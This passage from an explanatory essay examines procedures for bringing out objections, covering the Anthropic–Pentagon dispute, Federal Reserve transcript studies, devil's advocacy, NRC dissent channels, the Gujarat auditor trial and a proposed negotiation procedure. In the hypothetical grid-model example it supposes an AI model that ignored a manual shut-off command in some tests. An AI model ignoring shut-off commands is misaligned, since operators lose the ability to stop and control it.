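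Written positions helped in both disputes. Wiener could compare his bill with Anthropic's list line by line, and Lin could read three months of emails to see whether the company had been hostile. One claim that remained in dispute, about calling Anthropic in real time, came from a spoken exchange at a meeting.

### Suppliers that raised no objection

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised the same concerns. He had a bargaining reason to say this, but it may well have been true. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost a customer, so his description is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to.

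A supplier that raises no concerns may have none, or may have decided not to risk a contract by raising them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. Some people at those companies evidently shared its objections, regardless of what their employers had told the Pentagon. In San Francisco, 38 people from across the industry warned that Anthropic's punishment would "chill open deliberation" about AI. Trade associations reported that government contractors feared similar treatment. These statements express fears and were made to help one side win a case. They do not show that any company has since dropped an objection.

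A company that signed despite private objections would be hard to find. Anthropic's dispute is unusually well documented because it refused, published its reasons and sued. The Intercept had to sue to get military contract records for OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, which Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Even a complete contract would show only the terms that a company accepted. A small supplier that got most of its income from the Pentagon and signed in January because it could not afford to refuse would look the same as one that had no doubts.

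## Procedures meant to bring out disagreement, and how well they work

A customer cannot tell whether a supplier that raises no objections has no doubts or is afraid to mention them, but it can change the conditions in which the supplier speaks. It can hold the talks in public or in private, appoint someone to argue the other side, promise a written answer to every objection, or change who pays the people who check the product. Researchers have tested some of these remedies far more thoroughly than others.

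### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has 19 members: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the twelve presidents of its regional banks. All speak at meetings, but only twelve vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members discovered that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and soon extended the rule to future meetings.

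This gave researchers a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter would. Members had neither wanted nor expected the change. Researchers could use the transcripts to compare what members said when they thought no outsider would read their words with what they said once they knew outsiders would. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

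The committee's published votes had always hidden some disagreement. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said with how they voted between 1989 and 1997. Voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time but cast 7.5% of their votes against it. Members without a vote disagreed aloud 19.3% of the time. (Meade later corrected the two rates of spoken disagreement, originally published as 28% and 34%.) Meade suggests that a member might not think a small difference worth an official dissent, might want to support a chairman who has to defend the policy in Congress, or might speak to influence the next meeting.

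*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared meetings before and after 1993 to test whether publication suppressed the spoken disagreement too. Members became less likely to disagree with Greenspan after 1993. An earlier version (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports the same effect for opinions on the current interest rate and on the committee's signal about future changes.

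Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted the dissents in the same data, leaving out 1993. The figures for presidents below are their totals minus their figures for governors.

| Voting members, 32 meetings in each period | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors disagreeing aloud | 17 | 5 |
| Presidents disagreeing aloud | 31 | 22 |
| Governors voting against | 16 | 2 |
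| Presidents voting against | 19 | 11 |

Governors' spoken disagreements fell by 71% and presidents' by 29%. Swank and colleagues think the governors had moved their arguments to private meetings held beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan used to visit the governors individually in the week before a meeting. Greenspan later asked for their views at a board meeting the day before, which Meyer described as a much truer exchange of ideas than the official meeting. The regional presidents did not take part in these discussions.

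Meyer joined too late to know whether such conversations were rarer before 1993. President Clinton also appointed several new governors in these years, which may explain part of the fall. Swank and colleagues checked whether the committee had easier decisions to make after 1993 and found no sign that it did. By their count, the committee changed interest rates twice as often as before.

### More preparation and fewer questions

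Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, started from two opposite predictions: people who know that outsiders will judge them should prepare harder, but they should also be more afraid of looking foolish and may stay close to what everyone else says. Because a count of dissents can only detect the second effect, Hansen and colleagues analysed the words spoken. They used an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together into topics, then estimates how much of each speech dealt with each topic.

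They separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members reported on the economy, using analysis they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan said which policy he wanted and the others responded, with less opportunity to prepare.

After publication began, the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have given longer prepared speeches and argued less. But the economy was also changing, and the Federal Reserve had begun lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short interruptions.

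To isolate the effect of publication, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Publication should affect newcomers more, because they still have to earn a reputation, while someone who has worked at the Federal Reserve for decades already has one. Anything that affects all members equally, such as a recession, drops out of the comparison.

For example, the effect of publication on how many numbers a member used in an economic report fell by 0.21 for each extra year of experience. Relative to a colleague with 20 more years of experience, a member's count therefore rose by 4.2 (20 × 0.21), about half the pre-publication average of 8.3. The table gives the other main results for the same 20-year gap, as percentages of each measure's average before publication.

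| Change in newcomers relative to veterans | Report on the economy | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Topics | Less like their colleagues' | Narrower |

Newcomers prepared more and then took less part in the debate over what to do. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rule had changed in October 1990 and found almost no significant effects, which suggests that newcomers' behaviour was not already diverging from that of veterans.

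The evidence that newcomers also disagreed less with Greenspan is weaker. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member discussed to estimate how likely that member was to dissent, and by that measure newcomers became about three percentage points more likely to go along with him. When they used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of who had dissented, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

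Hansen and colleagues then asked which effect mattered more. If newcomers had become better informed, their colleagues should have taken up their topics. Newcomers' topics did become better predictors of what the others, including Greenspan, talked about later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. This is plausible, but a newcomer who could guess what the chairman would want to discuss next would also look influential by this measure.

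*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) addresses the quality of the advice more directly, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It also found less disagreement after publication, particularly among governors. But its model allows for members who lean towards higher or lower interest rates whatever the evidence. If these members know that outsiders will read their words, they have a reason to hide this leaning and recommend what an unbiased expert would.

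They estimate that publication made a correct recommendation more likely on average, helping in recessions and doing some harm in booms. "Correct" here depends on the model, because nobody observed which policy was right at each meeting. Still, the result is a good reason not to count every lost dissent as a loss of information. If a member who always wants higher rates stops saying so, the committee may lose very little.

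A dissent that doesn't change other members' votes can still matter if it changes the chair's mind. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) reports that the chair's preferred policy change carries over almost one for one into the committee's decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Similarly, in a negotiation with one dominant funder, an objection is useful mainly if the funder hears it early enough to reconsider.

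The effect of publicity probably depends on the kind of objection. It should help bring out a problem that someone could find by studying the data for another week, but it is likely to suppress a half-formed worry like Roger Boisjoly's about the shuttle's seals, which he could not quantify when NASA asked. Central bankers are also unusually secure because they can't lose their salaries by saying something on the record that annoys a customer, so publicity might silence a dependent supplier more than it silenced them.

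### Open and closed doors in a negotiation

Unlike Federal Reserve committee members, who are supposed to want the same thing, negotiators represent different sides and have a reason to perform when their own side is watching. David Stasavage, who also worked on the Federal Reserve study, analysed this problem in *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004). Voters or shareholders often don't know whether their negotiator shares their interests. In public, negotiators can reassure them by taking a tough position, even if it makes the talks more likely to break down. In private, they can concede a point without looking disloyal.

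Negotiators may also want to look skilful. Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models negotiators who differ in how well they can judge what the other side will accept. If the people they represent can watch, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, to pass for skilled ones.

Both arguments come from mathematical models, but they fit the earlier cases of Baruch, Hegseth and Amodei, whose public commitments left them little room to compromise. Such commitments can also protect an objection, so this isn't necessarily a reason to prefer secrecy.

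Rules that open a meeting to outsiders may move the real talks elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full* makes this argument about the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states negotiate laws. It uses data from 1990 to 2019 to examine informal breaks in formal meetings, and argues that negotiators have most reason to retreat into these breaks when an issue is sensitive or contested at home. Outsiders would then have access to the least informative part of the negotiation.

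Countries that bring a trade dispute to the World Trade Organization first consult in private, partly because governments settle more easily that way. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that this privacy also lets the two sides make deals that harm countries outside the talks, and tests the argument with trade figures for individual products. Suppose country A complains that country B's tariffs are too high. B could settle by buying more from A and less from country C. That would satisfy both A and B, who might not notice the harm to C.

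An AI company and a government could do something similar if the company agreed to drop an objection in return for a larger contract. Both might call the talks a success, but the people exposed to the risk would have lost the only party arguing for caution. Private talks are therefore easier to justify when someone who represents those people can attend, or can read a full record before the agreement takes effect. Publishing the record five years later would be too late to protect them, though it might still discourage the negotiators from making a deal they would be ashamed of.

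### Appointing a critic

A group that fears it is agreeing too easily can assign one member to argue against its plan. In devil's advocacy, this critic attacks the plan and its assumptions without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the critic builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates both plans.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both methods with ordinary consensus discussion in a laboratory experiment on business strategy. Groups using either method produced better recommendations and stated better assumptions than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry did best at bringing out assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. Lower satisfaction and acceptance would matter in a negotiation, since the parties usually have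 to carry out the agreement together.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups with an appointed critic or a rival plan did significantly better than their average member. Consensus groups did not, so their discussion seems to have added little to what a typical member could have done alone. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, report that past research found appointed critics and rival plans both worked better than relying on an expert's advice without structured conflict.

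In experiments, Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who were appointed to criticise. The sincere dissenters prompted other people to think of more and better solutions. People who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the view they already held.

Several things probably make an appointed critic less effective than a sincere dissenter. Listeners know that an appointed critic may not believe the criticism, so they learn nothing from the critic's willingness to make it. A sincere dissenter risks disapproval, which suggests that he or she has seen something worth the risk. An appointed critic also has less reason than a sincere one to answer a weak reply with a better argument. And a group that has listened to its official critic may feel it has done enough to consider objections.

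These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the studies made different comparisons. Schweiger and colleagues compared having an appointed critic with having none, while Nemeth and colleagues compared an appointed critic with one who really disagreed. Appointing a critic is probably worthwhile when nobody in the room has doubts, but if somebody does, the group should find that person.

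Assigning a devil's advocate would have done little in two of the cases described earlier. Thiokol already had two determined critics on the night before the Challenger launch, and its managers overruled them. The FAA case was a hidden profile, where a critic who lacks the missing fact can only criticise what the group already knows. A devil's advocate there could have asked hard questions about MCAS but would not have known that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it.

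### A right to a written answer

An organisation can also give sincere dissenters a procedure for objecting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two formal dissent channels that apply at different times.

The non-concurrence process applies before a decision is final:

1. A manager circulates a draft, such as a safety evaluation, to the staff who have to agree to it.
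2. An employee who disagrees can refuse to concur and writes down the reasons.
3. The employee's supervisor adds comments.
4. The official responsible for the draft answers in writing. That official can change the draft or issue it over the objection.
5. The objection and the answer stay on file with the document, and the employee can ask for the agency to publish them.

A differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already adopted:

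1. The employee submits a written statement of the disagreement and its possible consequences.
2. A senior manager appoints a panel, normally of three people, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the places.
3. The panel interviews the employee, studies the question and reports to the manager.
4. The manager decides and explains the decision in writing.
5. The employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff.

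The non-concurrence process could have changed what happened on the Challenger call. When Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, the Thiokol engineers could let their managers' decision stand by saying nothing. Under a rule like non-concurrence, NASA would have needed Boisjoly's written agreement, so he would have had to give it or refuse.

In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, submitted a differing professional opinion. He argued that nearby earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should not keep running until its owner had shown it could withstand such shaking. The agency rejected his opinion and, in 2014, his appeal. As the procedure promises, he got a reasoned answer from officials who had the power to act. Whether he was right about the earthquakes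 is a separate question, and a channel that accepted every objection would be useless. But the agency whose position he was challenging made the final decision.

In 2016 seven NRC engineers petitioned their own agency as private citizens because they were worried about an electrical fault that could disable safety equipment at most American reactors. They could have used either internal procedure, so they evidently thought a public petition would achieve something that those procedures would not.

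The NRC employs nearly 3,000 people, but staff submit only a handful of differing professional opinions in a typical year. Managers may settle most disputes earlier, or few employees may think the procedure is worth the trouble. Fear probably explains part of the low number, since some NRC employees have said in the agency's own surveys that they expected a formal dissent to harm their careers. The right to an answer makes an objection more likely to have an effect, but it does little to stop a manager from holding the objection against an employee when deciding on a promotion.

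The case for these channels therefore rests on experience and common sense, without a controlled comparison between offices that have them and offices that don't. A large agency could run such a trial by introducing the procedure in half its offices first, chosen at random, and counting the serious faults each half caught before a decision and those that came to light afterwards.

### Who pays the checker

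The evidence for changing who pays an inspector is much better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly reports from outside auditors. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year trial with the state's environmental regulator, involving 473 factories. They assigned about half of them at random to a new system, which made four changes:

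- The regulator's partners in the trial assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

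The fall in pollution is important because honest reports might not have led factories to pollute less. Factory owners presumably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on a bad report once it could believe one.

The trial changed four things together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Repeat measurements could have a large effect even if the auditors' pay still came from the same source. Suppose a false report brings an auditor future business worth 10, and exposure would cost 100 in lost work. If technicians check one report in 20, the auditor's expected loss from lying is 5, which is less than the gain of 10. If they check one in five, the expected loss rises to 20, and the auditor does better by reporting honestly.

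The factories' auditors had much the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX for the FAA. But AI evaluators need the companies' permission to do their work even when they take no payment, so paying them from a central fund would remove only part of their dependence.

For the Gujarat result to carry over to AI evaluators, at least four other conditions would have to hold:

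- *Access by right.* Gujarat's factories had to accept an audit. An evaluator who enters by invitation can lose access after an honest report, whoever pays the fee.
- *A result that someone else can check.* A technician can put a second probe in a chimney. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research was so uncertain that it would be hard to reward accuracy or prove that an evaluator had shaded the answer.
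- *Enough evaluators.* Random assignment works if many auditors can do the job. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and some of their staff have friends at the companies.
- *Consequences.* Gujarat's regulator had legal limits to enforce. A report that an AI model is dangerous will change a company's behaviour only if a regulator, a customer or the company's own board is prepared to act on it.

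A government could create the first and last conditions by law and encourage the third by funding more evaluators. Meeting the second is a scientific problem. Until researchers solve it, repeat checks would work best on narrow questions with clear answers, such as whether a model passed a specified test or whether a company supplied all the records it promised.

### A procedure for a negotiation

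Negotiators can combine several of these remedies. Suppose an AI company wants to sell a city's electricity operator a model that would help run the grid. Four people from the company and three from the operator will negotiate. They first choose a recorder from outside both organisations, whom neither side can dismiss alone.

Before anyone says whether they favour the deal, each of the seven privately sends the recorder a list of their objections, the facts behind them and roughly how likely they think each problem is. They leave out prices and anything else they are holding back for bargaining. One company engineer writes that the model ignored a manual shut-off command in two of 40 tests, and thinks there is a one in five chance that this would matter in use.

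The recorder removes the names and sends everyone the whole list at the same time. The group then discusses each item before anyone states a preference, and the most senior people speak last. If an objection needs defending and its author is willing, the author defends it. The group appoints a devil's advocate only if the list is nearly empty.

Each side's signatory answers every objection in writing, either accepting it, rejecting it with reasons or naming a test that would settle it. For the shut-off command, the company agrees to fix the fault and run 60 new tests. If the model still ignored the command 5% of the time, its chance of passing all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05. Passing them all would be good evidence that the fault had become rarer, but would not prove that it had gone.

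Finally, each participant tells the recorder in writing whether the answers have dealt with their objections and whether they have any others. The recorder sends any unresolved objections to the boards of both organisations before anyone signs the contract. The talks stay private, but the city's safety regulator receives the complete record.

| Step | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Write objections down separately and in advance | Indirect. Hidden-profile experiments show that groups miss facts only one member knows, but not that this step would cure it in a real negotiation |
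| Discuss the facts before stating preferences | Good in the laboratory, where groups that did this solved hidden profiles much more often |
| Remove names | Little. It should reduce fear, but colleagues may guess who wrote a technical objection |
| Let real dissenters speak, and appoint one only if there are none | Good in the laboratory |
| Answer every objection in writing | Experience at the NRC, without a controlled trial |
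| Send unresolved objections above the negotiators | Cases such as Challenger, where senior officials said they would have acted |
| Keep the talks private but give a regulator the record | Mixed. The Federal Reserve studies found both benefits and costs from keeping a record for outsiders |
| Use a recorder neither side can dismiss | Indirect support from Gujarat, where auditors became more honest once factories no longer chose or paid them |

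The procedure would take perhaps a week. That is short for a contract that lasts years, but it is more time than Thiokol had. The procedure could produce a long list of trivial objections, or give someone who opposes the deal for other reasons a way to delay it. The signatories can limit both problems by answering each minor point in a sentence and setting a deadline in advance.

Written objections also create a legal risk. Greg Brockman's private journal was shown to a jury, and a company's lawyers may advise its engineers to write as little as possible. A law that stopped courts from using the recorder's file against the people who wrote it would help, but it would also have to stop companies from keeping their worst secrets out of court by sending them to the recorder.

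The procedure protects least against a party that wants to deceive. A company that knows about a defect can leave it off the list, just as it could have kept quiet in a meeting. But it would then have to state falsely in writing that it had no other objections, which would make the deception easier to prove and punish than if it had only kept quiet.
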